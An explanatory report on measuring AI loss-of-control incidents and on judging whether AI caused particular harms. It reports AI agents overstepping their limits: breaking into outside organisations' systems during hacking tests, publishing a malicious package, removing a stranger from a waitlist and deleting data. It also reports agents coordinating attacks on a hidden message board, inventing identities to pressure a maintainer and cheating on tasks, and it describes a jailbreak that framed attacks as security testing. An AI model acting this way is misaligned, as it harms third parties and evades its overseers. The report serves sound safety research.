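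The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports of AI systems that acted against their users' wishes in ordinary use. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with money from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the observatory's method and its first five months of results.

They count scheming, which is both covert and contrary to what users or developers want, and "scheming-related" behaviour, which may have only one of these features. For example, an agent that openly ignores an order to stop is acting against what users or developers want, but not covertly.

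The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. This produced 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones and left 183,420. This filter was deliberately lenient, and many of the remaining posts may contain no credible evidence, although the researchers call them "transcripts" in the paper's abstract.

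A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows apparent misalignment or concealment, and an ordinary mistake must be a less likely explanation. A score of 7 requires strong, verifiable evidence of strategic behaviour over several steps or notable concealment. The model was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8.

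Monthly incidents grew much faster than online discussion of the subject:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The comparison makes it unlikely that the rise comes only from people talking more about AI misbehaviour. False positives probably don't explain it either. If the scoring model wrongly accepted one post in 500, about 370 of the 895 reports would be false. But at a constant error rate, false reports would have grown only 1.7-fold, in line with all posts on the subject. Genuine reports would then have grown by more than the total.

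The study did not measure how much people used AI agents. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, came out during the study, as did new agent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, the number of incidents per task did not rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or a greater willingness to post good evidence could explain the increase. Only the AI companies have the figures needed to settle the question.

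### The Observatory's July figures

The count rose again in the summer. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), reports that the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, bringing the total to 1,664 by 9 August. July's near-doubling followed a fall. June's figure is about 5.3 incidents a day, half the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The new record, 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, was only 8% above that peak.

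Publicity may also have contributed. In the second half of July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which could have made people more likely to notice and post about their own agents. The first study compared incidents with all posts on the subject, and doing the same for July would help to show how much publicity mattered. In The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026), the researchers themselves caution that reports posted on X give only a partial picture.

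Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory found most incidents caused no significant harm, but a growing proportion were of higher severity. This is easy to misread, because "severity" here refers to the degree of deception or misalignment, not to the damage. In one recent case, an Australian's AI agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. The agent apologised but could not restore the other member's position. The behaviour is troubling, but the other member lost only a place on a waiting list.

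In the first study, the incidents with the clearest scheming did not cause the most damage. The only incident that scored 8 was an agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Other agents did much more measurable damage. One deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work, another gave away about $270,000 in cryptocurrency, and a coding tool at Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think misunderstood instructions or poor judgement might explain these cases better than scheming does. So far, the scores would therefore have been a poor predictor of damage.

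A researcher who combined the Observatory's data with other databases could count the same events twice and overstate how bad they were. For example, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, records the news story about more than 300 July cases as one incident. It also lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, although the Observatory reported that most cases did little harm.

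### The break-ins of summer 2026

The best-known near misses of 2026 came from tests of how well AI models can hack. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that the models took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and reached a database that Hugging Face uses in its live operations. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. The known harm was the unauthorised access and the work of responding to it.

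There had been earlier signs. OpenAI disclosed that previous models had met the same obstacle in its test environment and given up, so the absence of escapes until then had depended partly on the models' limits and not just on the strength of the barrier. OpenAI also revealed in August that its agents had been planning the attack together in early May, more than two months before the public heard of it. Axios reports that thousands of agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on a secret message board. The messages would have been useful warnings if somebody had read and understood them in time.

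On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most harmful case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers belonging to people outside the test.

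The UK AI Security Institute followed on 4 August with a report on its own tests. The Institute for Security and Technology counts 17 unsanctioned actions in the report, 15 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, while Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gives the total as 19. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. The UK institute found no evidence that any of the actions caused harm. The open-source case is therefore a near miss in the narrow sense, since the maintainer's refusal prevented it from being worse.

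More disclosures came in the following weeks. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four break-ins instead of three. It concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but finds no attempt to hide what they had done. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The problem therefore affected more than one company's models and test environments.

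By the end of September, a much larger number was circulating. Mills (2026), in *Scoop* for Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) repeated the figure and added in its headline that some incidents involved government sites. The number refers to events under investigation, not confirmed break-ins or cases of harm. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describes them more loosely as episodes in which models behaved unexpectedly. Some may turn out to be serious intrusions and others harmless, so the figure can't be compared with the three or four incidents that Anthropic had confirmed.

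### What a denominator adds

Anthropic's first review is unusually informative because the company published how many test runs it had examined. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* explains that the review looked for signs that models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It covered 141,006 runs and found six that were involved in the break-ins:

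6 ÷ 141,006 = about 1 in 23,500

If the rate stayed the same, a million similar runs would produce about 43 with a break-in. The rate also gives later reviews a baseline. If Anthropic examined the same number of runs by its next model and found 30 cases, it could be fairly confident that something had got worse.

The estimate is less precise than one based on six independent events, because the six runs came from only three incidents, and runs in the same faulty environment are likely to go wrong together. Counting incidents gives a range for the true rate of about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000, compared with about 1 in 65,000 to 1 in 11,000 if the six runs were independent.

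The choice of denominator matters even more. A model in a properly sealed environment can't break into a real company, so we can't learn from those runs whether it would. Suppose that only 600 of the runs had a working internet connection and a task that might lead to a break-in. The rate among those would be 1%, over 200 times higher. The rate across all runs helps Anthropic judge its testing operation as a whole, but anyone studying how Claude behaves when it has the opportunity to break in needs the rate among those 600.

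The same arithmetic provides a check on the report of tens of thousands of incidents. At Anthropic's rate, it would take 470 million runs to produce 20,000 break-ins. That many runs is conceivable if the companies searched their training records as well as their tests. Otherwise, the investigators were probably counting much milder events.

### Whether Level 2 was the right rating

The Institute for Security and Technology placed the Hugging Face, Anthropic and UK cases at Level 2 of its warning scale for loss of control. Its analysts chose that level because the behaviour had moved from testing into real systems and because all the cases involved the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

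The first reason is debatable, because every case arose during an evaluation. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) notes that the companies had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards, and that the models were trying to complete their assigned tests. Experts told Axios that preventable weaknesses in the test environments were to blame. Level 1 is for indications that appear only in research or controlled evaluations, so the cases would be Level 1 if classified by what the models were being used for. The institute instead classified them by where the effects occurred, which was on the servers of companies that had not agreed to take part.

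Under the scale's original definition, the cases reach Level 2 even if they all count as test results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined Level 2 as requiring either isolated incidents in ordinary use or several research findings that converge on one indicator. But a Level 2 rating based only on test results doesn't show how often agents do such things for ordinary customers. The August analysis replaces "or" with "and", so it requires both kinds of evidence.

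According to the institute, all the cases had three conditions in common: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The missing filters are a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from the public versions of these models. The other two conditions are less reassuring, because many people give agents internet access and leave them to work alone.

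The Observatory's reports come from ordinary use and could support a higher rating than the more famous break-ins do. Level 3 covers several incidents in ordinary use with a consistent pattern, and behaviour that becomes more frequent. Hundreds of reports of agents ignoring instructions or lying about their work arguably fit that description, although most are minor and nobody has checked them all. The institute rated only the cases it analysed, so an assessor who included the Observatory's reports might reach Level 3 on the same scale.

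### Ability and conduct

Tests can also measure danger before any incident happens. Some measure what a model can do, and others measure how it behaves when it has a chance to break the rules.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models' ability to take over simulated company networks. Its December 2026 paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, had never compromised that network, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

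This is a large and well-measured change in a few months, but it is a change in potential rather than actual harm. The models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The test also can't show whether a model would attack a network without being asked. Since both models now succeed every time, the test can no longer distinguish them from a stronger model.

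Gray Swan, a security company, measures conduct. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios, so they don't mean that Grok cheats on half of what its users ask. Cheating on a task is much less serious than attacking a company, though the Hugging Face break-in began with agents trying to do well on a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so its measured rate may be lower than its rate in ordinary use. The rates also don't measure how much damage each model could do.

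GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in the table and is also one of the two models that beat the UK institute's hardest network. It looks like the safest of the five if judged only by conduct, but very worrying if judged only by ability. Neither measure is enough, because harm depends on both how often a model attempts violations and how often it succeeds. Suppose one model tries something forbidden in 1% of tasks and succeeds 90% of the time, while another tries in 50% of tasks and succeeds 1% of the time. The first causes nine successful violations per thousand tasks and the second causes five, so the model that tries less often does more harm. Each of its successes may also be more harmful, since a more capable model can attack more valuable targets.

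Both kinds of test also leave out exposure, so neither can show how many incidents a model will cause once people start using it.

### Events that weaken a safety claim

Another proposal is to define an incident as any event that weakens a claim on which a developer's case for safety depends, whether or not the event causes harm. UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles, already links measurements to specific safety claims, so a bad measurement counts against a claim even if nobody has crashed.

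In Anthropic's case, one such claim would have been that its test environments had no internet access. The configuration error made that claim false. Under this definition, finding the open connection would have been an incident, even before any model used it. It might also have been an incident when OpenAI's earlier models gave up at the obstacle that later ones overcame. A company's argument that its barrier is strong becomes weaker if it turns out that the models merely stopped trying, even if nothing escaped.

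A numerical claim allows a more exact test. Suppose a developer had claimed that break-ins would happen in no more than one test run in 100,000. It should then have expected at most 1.4 in 141,006 runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of six or more would be only about 0.3%, so seeing six would be strong evidence against the claim. But if the six runs are treated as three incidents, the chance of at least that many is about 17%, which is only weak evidence against the claim. The developer would need to decide in advance whether to count runs or incidents, because it would be tempting to choose the count that favors its claim later.

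This definition would give earlier warning than one based on injuries or losses, and it would direct attention to the safeguards that matter most. It would be a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that published 50 precise claims would have many more chances to record an incident than one that promised only to take safety seriously. Regulators would have to specify the claims, because companies that wrote their own would learn to keep them vague.

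A weakened claim in a safety case doesn't always make harm more likely. If a company says it reviews every alert within an hour and one review takes 70 minutes, the claim is false but the danger has hardly changed. Each event would need a weight based on how much the safety case relies on the claim it weakens, and setting those weights would take some of the same judgement that severity scales require.

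### Whether any indicator has predicted harm

A useful leading indicator should predict harm better than the amount of use alone does. This standard is hard to meet. In Yorio and Moore's study of American mines, data on events without injury improved predictions of deaths very little once the researchers accounted for hours worked. Nobody has yet shown that an AI indicator can do better.

The Observatory's count was a poor warning sign in its first summer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare it to near-miss reporting in aviation, and they warned before the break-ins that agents' disregard for instructions could develop into something worse. That general warning was reasonable, but the monthly count fell to half its earlier peak in June, when OpenAI's agents had already begun planning the Hugging Face attack, and rose in July as the news came out. A company that used the count to decide when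 to tighten security would have relaxed it at the wrong time. The Observatory monitors public posts about ordinary use, though, and these attacks came from inside companies' tests.

Tests of ability have a somewhat better record of predicting harm. Models became able to take over the UK institute's small simulated network in April, and the public learned of attacks on real systems in July. However, the first of Anthropic's break-ins also dates from April, so the test result gave little or no warning of it. One sequence of events would be weak evidence anyway, because AI models improved at many things in those months and almost any of their scores would have risen before the attacks.

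Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have predicted anything, but it could be tested soon. Companies would need to publish each model's number of serious incidents per million agent tasks in 2027, broken down by the kind of access the agents had. If ranking the five models in the table above by incident rate gave the same order as ranking them by cheating rate, that would be impressive, since the chance of this happening by luck is one in 120. Researchers could run the same comparison with ability scores, and then with ability scores and cheating rates combined.

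They would also have to allow for how companies respond to the warnings. Verma says AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's break-ins, so escapes could become rare even if the models are no more trustworthy than before. One way to address this is to record attempts as well as successes. An agent that tries to leave a sealed environment and fails has done no harm, but a rise in such attempts would be visible even if none succeeded, provided that someone is looking for them.

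## Did AI cause a particular harm?

To test whether an indicator predicts harm from AI, researchers need a list of harms that AI caused. Whoever decides what belongs on the list often has only a news story or a legal complaint as evidence, and AI is rarely the only thing that went wrong.

### The but-for test and where it fails

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would still have happened without the suspected cause. By this test, Air Canada's chatbot caused the airline's loss, because the airline would not have owed the customer a refund if the chatbot had not invented a refund policy. But the answer can depend on what would have taken the AI's place, since a poorly trained employee might have made the same mistake.

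The but-for test gives the wrong answer when something else would have been enough to cause the harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports that the AI Incident Database received about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The database's editors held the reports back until someone could point to a known misidentification. They also saw that the case might fail the test, because the checkpoint's human operators might impose the same harms without the software.

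Suppose the software wrongly flags a traveller and the guards detain him because of it, but they would have detained him anyway. The flag fails the but-for test, although it is the reason they stopped him. Legal theorists have an alternative, the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The flag counts as a cause under this test because the flag and the guards' response to it were together sufficient for the detention, and that set would not have been sufficient without the flag.

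The test is also hard to apply when a person acts on what an AI tells them. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by the parents of a woman who died. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Without the schedule, she might have kept taking her medication or asked a doctor, but she might also have stopped more abruptly. Even if a chat log showed that she was considering one of these, it couldn't establish what she would have done.

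A different problem arises when many small contributions add up to one harm. Suppose 50 people use Grok to make sexualised images of the same woman, and any 30 of the images would have been enough to drive her out of her job. Removing one image leaves 49, which is still enough, so no single image passes the but-for test, even though together they drove her out. Under the NESS test, each image is a cause because it belongs to a set of 30 that would not have been enough without it. Gomez and colleagues found the but-for question "unanswerable" for single interactions, both for the Grok images and for psychological harm from chatbots.

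### Causation and responsibility

An AI system can cause a harm that is somebody else's fault. In a Los Angeles insurance case, lawyers for State Farm filed citations to cases that an AI research tool had made up. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Submitted in California Insurance Lawsuit* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, classes this as a malfunction that led directly to harm. But the citations reached the court only because the lawyers didn't check them properly. The tool and the lawyers were both causes, and most people would put much of the blame on the lawyers. Likewise, in Anthropic's break-ins of 2026, the models' actions were one cause, and the configuration error that left the models connected to the internet was another.

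Courts mainly decide who is responsible, and they can sometimes do so without determining whether AI was involved. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a March 2026 divorce appeal in the Nebraska Supreme Court, a lawyer's brief cited several cases that don't exist and misquoted many real ones. He denied using AI and blamed a cracked laptop screen and a mix-up between drafts. The court held that its analysis was the same either way, because a lawyer must check what he files. It struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred him for discipline. That was a sensible way to decide the case, but anyone compiling AI incidents still can't tell from the ruling whether AI was involved.

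### A death after conversations with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from people who loved him (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

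OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued the chatbot had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also quotes him as telling ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

Both accounts could be largely true. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts show that he was at risk without ChatGPT, but not that he would have died that spring without it. ChatGPT's advice to seek help might have had little effect if its other messages undermined it. OpenAI's argument leads naturally to the question of what would have happened without ChatGPT, while a claim of defective design depends on what would have happened with a safer version, such as one that ended the conversation. California juries usually decide whether a defendant's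 conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. It must be more than a trivial factor but need not be the only cause.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was in place, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raine case. It dealt with procedure and did not decide what caused any of the deaths.

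More suits have followed, but the number of suits is a poor measure of harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight that state attorneys general filed separately in October. The states have the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical. A tracker that counted each complaint as an incident would count many of the same allegations eight times.

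### What Claude added to an espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. People also chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and tricked it into helping by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

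How much of the harm AI caused depends on how many break-ins the same group would have managed without it. The 80–90% figure does not show that AI was 80–90% responsible, or that 80–90% of the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the group's staff could have attacked only ten of the 30 targets by hand, and one attack in ten succeeds with either method. The group would then have broken into one organisation instead of three, so AI added two break-ins even though it was used in all three.

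The real figure could be higher or lower. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, which suggests they could have carried out at least some of the attacks without Claude. Claude also invented some login details and exaggerated some of its findings, so people had to check its work. But it could make thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could match. The group might have used another company's model instead, in which case the extra break-ins would have depended on AI but not on Claude. Anthropic's report left out the technical traces that would have let other security teams look for the same attack in their own records.

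Gomez and colleagues found this case easier to classify than the chatbot harms because they could identify AI's role in a specific chain of events. Knowing that AI played a part is enough to decide whether to count the campaign, but estimating how much harm AI added also requires estimating what the hackers could have done without it.

### A crash with driver assistance engaged

Driver-assistance systems steer and brake while a human supervises, so a crash often involves failures by both the system and the driver. In Florida in 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot system engaged ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. Tesla argued that he was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Lawyers for the victims argued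 that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla.

The jury was dividing responsibility, so this should not count as a third of an AI incident. If the driver would have watched the road without Autopilot, then Autopilot was a cause of the whole crash. If he would have reached for his phone in any car, and no version of the system would have stopped in time, Autopilot made no difference. The dispute about causation is therefore partly about how Autopilot affected the driver's behaviour before the crash.

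US regulators count crashes without first deciding whether driver assistance caused them. They require manufacturers to report serious crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This rule captures crashes in which the system switched off at the last moment, but also some that the system did nothing to cause.

Changes in how well people supervise a system can also change the trend in harm. Suppose a system makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year and drivers correct 990 of them, leaving ten crashes. If drivers come to trust the system more and correct only 980, crashes double although the software is no worse. The extra crashes are still harm from using the system, but engineers who assumed the software had deteriorated would look for the wrong fault.

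### How databases record doubt

Database editors can't wait for every dispute to end, especially when lawsuits take years. McGregor and colleagues therefore define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". This is looser than the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm. They also proposed a separate category, "issues", for alleged harms that have yet to occur or that nobody has detected. Editors could then record the checkpoint reports without claiming that anyone had been misidentified. The category could also encourage companies to disclose problems before settling how to classify them.

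Titles in the AI Incident Database often indicate how certain a claim is. One reads "Westlaw CoCounsel Reportedly Generated False Legal Quotations", while another states without qualification that a lawyer used Google's AI search tool. Titles are hard to analyse in bulk, so researchers have also proposed confidence labels. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that some uncertainty is unavoidable and that editors should record it. In one classification scheme applied to the database, editors mark each technical failure as "known" or "potential", so researchers can include or exclude the doubtful cases.

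Gomez and colleagues start their flowchart by asking whether AI caused the harm, and they attach confidence levels to the answer. They exclude any case that fails this step, however serious. This keeps out irrelevant cases, but it could also exclude relevant ones when evidence about AI's role arrives late, as it might for the alleged ricin plot.

Giudici and colleagues explain that in MIT's incident data, a "direct" severity rating covers harm directly associated with the incident, "indirect" covers secondary harm, and "inferred" covers harm that the rater deduces from the information available. If a medical chatbot recommended the wrong dose, the patient's poisoning would be direct and her family's lost income indirect. A rater might infer her distress if no report mentioned it. These labels don't measure confidence that AI was the cause, though the data have a separate column for confidence.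 A harm could be rated direct even if it later turned out that no AI was involved.

### A court case that may not involve AI

Without such labels, a database can list a case as an AI incident even when it's unclear whether AI was involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) examined a smaller database, the LLM Production Incident Tracker, in which the company Axis Intelligence listed 48 supposedly documented incidents. One was *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. The defence lawyer had cited two cases that don't exist. She admitted that she hadn't checked them properly and couldn't explain where they came from, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. According to Newsroom America, the court removed the citations and referred her for discipline without determining their origin.

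The tracker's entry accurately reported her denial but still listed generative AI as the system involved. Axis's own rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing where they came from. Its screening process requires a language model to quote the document exactly. This check can confirm that the quoted words appear in the document, but not that they support the classification. Newsroom America could not determine whether a model, a software rule or a human editor caused the mistake.

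The lawyer may still have used AI. The lawyer in the *Prososki* case also denied using AI, and the Nebraska Supreme Court called the false material only "potentially AI-generated". Nebraska Public Media's headline, *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026), left out "potentially". The headline was apparently right, since Divorce.law, citing a local television station, reports that the lawyer later admitted in an affidavit to using AI to draft the brief. An editor following Axis's rules in March would have had to leave out a real AI incident.

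It is better to include cases where AI's role is uncertain, label them, and update them later. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about invented citations and marks AI use in some of them as "Implied". In one of these, an Oklahoma judge wrote that a lawyer might have used AI or might just have been exceptionally sloppy.

### How the rules of inclusion change a trend

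One doubtful case among 48 hardly affects the total, but doubtful cases can greatly affect a trend if they become more common. The ten cases below are invented.

| Year | Case | Did AI take part? | Was it necessary for the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A patient follows a chatbot's wrong dose | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Driver assistance steers a car into a barrier | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | A coding agent deletes a customer's files | Yes | Yes |
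| 1 | A lawyer cites invented cases but denies using AI | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2 | A payment agent sends money to the wrong account | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | An AI medical note omits an allergy and the patient has a reaction | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | A fraudster uses a chatbot to polish a scam that already worked | Yes | No |
| 2 | A man harms himself after months of talking to a chatbot | Yes | Unknown |
| 2 | A judge suspects that AI invented a citation | Unknown | Unknown |
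| 2 | Staff blame an AI scheduler for an accident, but their employer denies using one | Unknown | Unknown |

Three possible rules give these totals:

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alleges or suspects that AI was involved | 4 | 6 | +50% |
| Evidence shows that AI took part | 3 | 4 | +33% |
| Evidence shows that the harm needed AI | 3 | 2 | −33% |

The loose rule would exaggerate the trend if people became quicker to suspect AI. A judge who found an invented citation in 2015 would probably have blamed a careless lawyer. The strict rule, by contrast, tends to make the latest year look safer than it was, because investigators have had less time to resolve recent cases. Depending on how the unknown cases turn out, the strict count is three or four in the first year and between two and five in the second, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 50%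 to a rise of 67%. Readers would not see that uncertainty if a database published only one of these totals.

### Evidence that would settle more cases

Logs would resolve many of the unknowns. Logged prompts, outputs and human approvals can show whether someone used AI and whether they changed what it produced. For driver assistance, a useful log would include the driver's steering and pedal use as well as the software's decisions. Chat logs can be very private, so investigators would need controlled access to them.

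Companies should also preserve the exact version of the model, along with its instructions, safety filters and any stored memory of the user, so that investigators can replay a conversation many times. If the original system gave a dangerous answer in 300 of 1,000 replays and a version with an extra safeguard did so in 10, that would be strong evidence that the missing safeguard made the dangerous answer more likely. Investigators would still need evidence about the user's life and plans to judge how the user would have responded to a safer answer. If the company had deleted the old version, replaying the conversation on its replacement might reveal nothing about the original fault.

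Independent investigators could combine these records with interviews and expert opinion. International aviation rules, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a precedent, provide for investigations that aim to prevent accidents instead of assigning blame. AI companies might share more with such investigators than with people suing them. The investigators would also have a reason to determine whether AI was involved at all, which the Nebraska court could leave open.

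## What share of a widespread harm is due to AI?

Even complete logs may not show whether one person would have come to harm without a chatbot. It is easier to estimate how many cases of harm a chatbot adds across a large group. Suppose researchers gave a chatbot to a million people chosen at random and withheld it from another million, and over the next year 1,200 people in the first group and 1,000 in the second went to hospital after harming themselves. The chatbot would have added about 200 cases, although nobody could tell which ones. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the chatbot.

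### Relative risk and attributable fractions

Epidemiologists calculate relative risk (RR) by dividing the risk among people exposed to a suspected cause by the risk among everyone else. Here it is 1.2. The attributable fraction among the exposed is the share of their cases that would not have occurred without the cause:

attributable fraction among the exposed = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

With a relative risk of 1.2 this gives 16.7%, or 200 of the 1,200 cases. In a whole population, only a share p of people may be exposed, so the fraction is smaller:

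population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

In a country of 5 million people where 40% use the chatbot, the same rates would produce 2,400 cases among the 2 million users and 3,000 among the other 3 million people. The chatbot would have added 400 of the 5,400 cases, or 7.4%, which matches the formula's result.

If the relative risk stayed at 1.2 while use grew from 10% to 50% of the population, the population fraction (the share of the harm due to AI) would rise from 2% to 9%, even though AI had not become more dangerous to any one user.

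Both fractions describe a net effect. A chatbot that led 1,000 people to harm themselves and talked 800 others out of it would also produce an excess of 200. A small excess, or none, can therefore hide serious harm to some users.

### Why a 1% rise in suicides would be hard to see

Suppose 500 million people use chatbots, and nine in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year if AI had no effect. That is 45,000 deaths a year. If chatbots raised the risk by 1%, another 450 people would die each year. The relative risk would be 1.01, and the attributable fraction would be 450 ÷ 45,450, or just under 1%. The number of users and the 1% increase are illustrative. The true effect could be larger or zero, or chatbots could reduce the risk.

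The suicide rate of nine per 100,000 is realistic. UN News (2025) gives the World Health Organization's (WHO) global figure for 2021 as 8.9, and the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) puts the 2019 rate at 9.0. But even a fall of 0.1 per 100,000 equals 500 deaths a year among 500 million people, enough to hide the extra 450. Rates range from 4.0 in the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region to 11.5 in Africa, so the expected number of deaths depends heavily on where the users live.

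According to WHO's *Suicide data*, 97 of 183 countries, with about 61% of the world's suicides, lack death records good enough to use directly, so the WHO estimates their rates with models. Some suicides are also recorded as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent.

A list of cases would not reveal the 450 either. If one in ten people who died had told a chatbot about their despair, investigators could collect about 4,500 disturbing chat logs even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. The list would also be unrepresentative. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that databases are unlikely to include a chatbot's responses unless the conversation led to physical harm, and that most high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers.

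Comparing users with non-users introduces another error, because vulnerable people may use chatbots more. Suppose 10% of a population is vulnerable and has 54 suicides per 100,000 people a year, while everyone else has four. Half the population uses chatbots, which have no effect on suicide, but 12% of users are vulnerable compared with 8% of non-users. Users will then have 10 suicides per 100,000 a year and non-users eight, an apparent relative risk of 1.25. This false 25% increase is 25 times as large as the 1% effect researchers were looking for.

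*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, describes some evidence of this pattern from a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as earlier diagnoses, but small errors in the adjustment could easily obscure a 1% effect.

### How climate scientists estimate the same fraction

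Climate scientists have a similar problem with single events. They can rarely prove that a particular heatwave would not have happened without global warming, so they estimate how much warming changed the chance of such a heatwave. The climate scientist Myles Allen suggested in 2003 that they borrow from epidemiology, as *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) recounts. The resulting measure is the fraction of attributable risk (FAR):

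FAR = 1 − P0 ÷ P1

P0 is the probability of the event without warming, and P1 is its probability with warming. P1 ÷ P0 is the relative risk (RR), so 1 − P0 ÷ P1 is the same as (RR − 1) ÷ RR.

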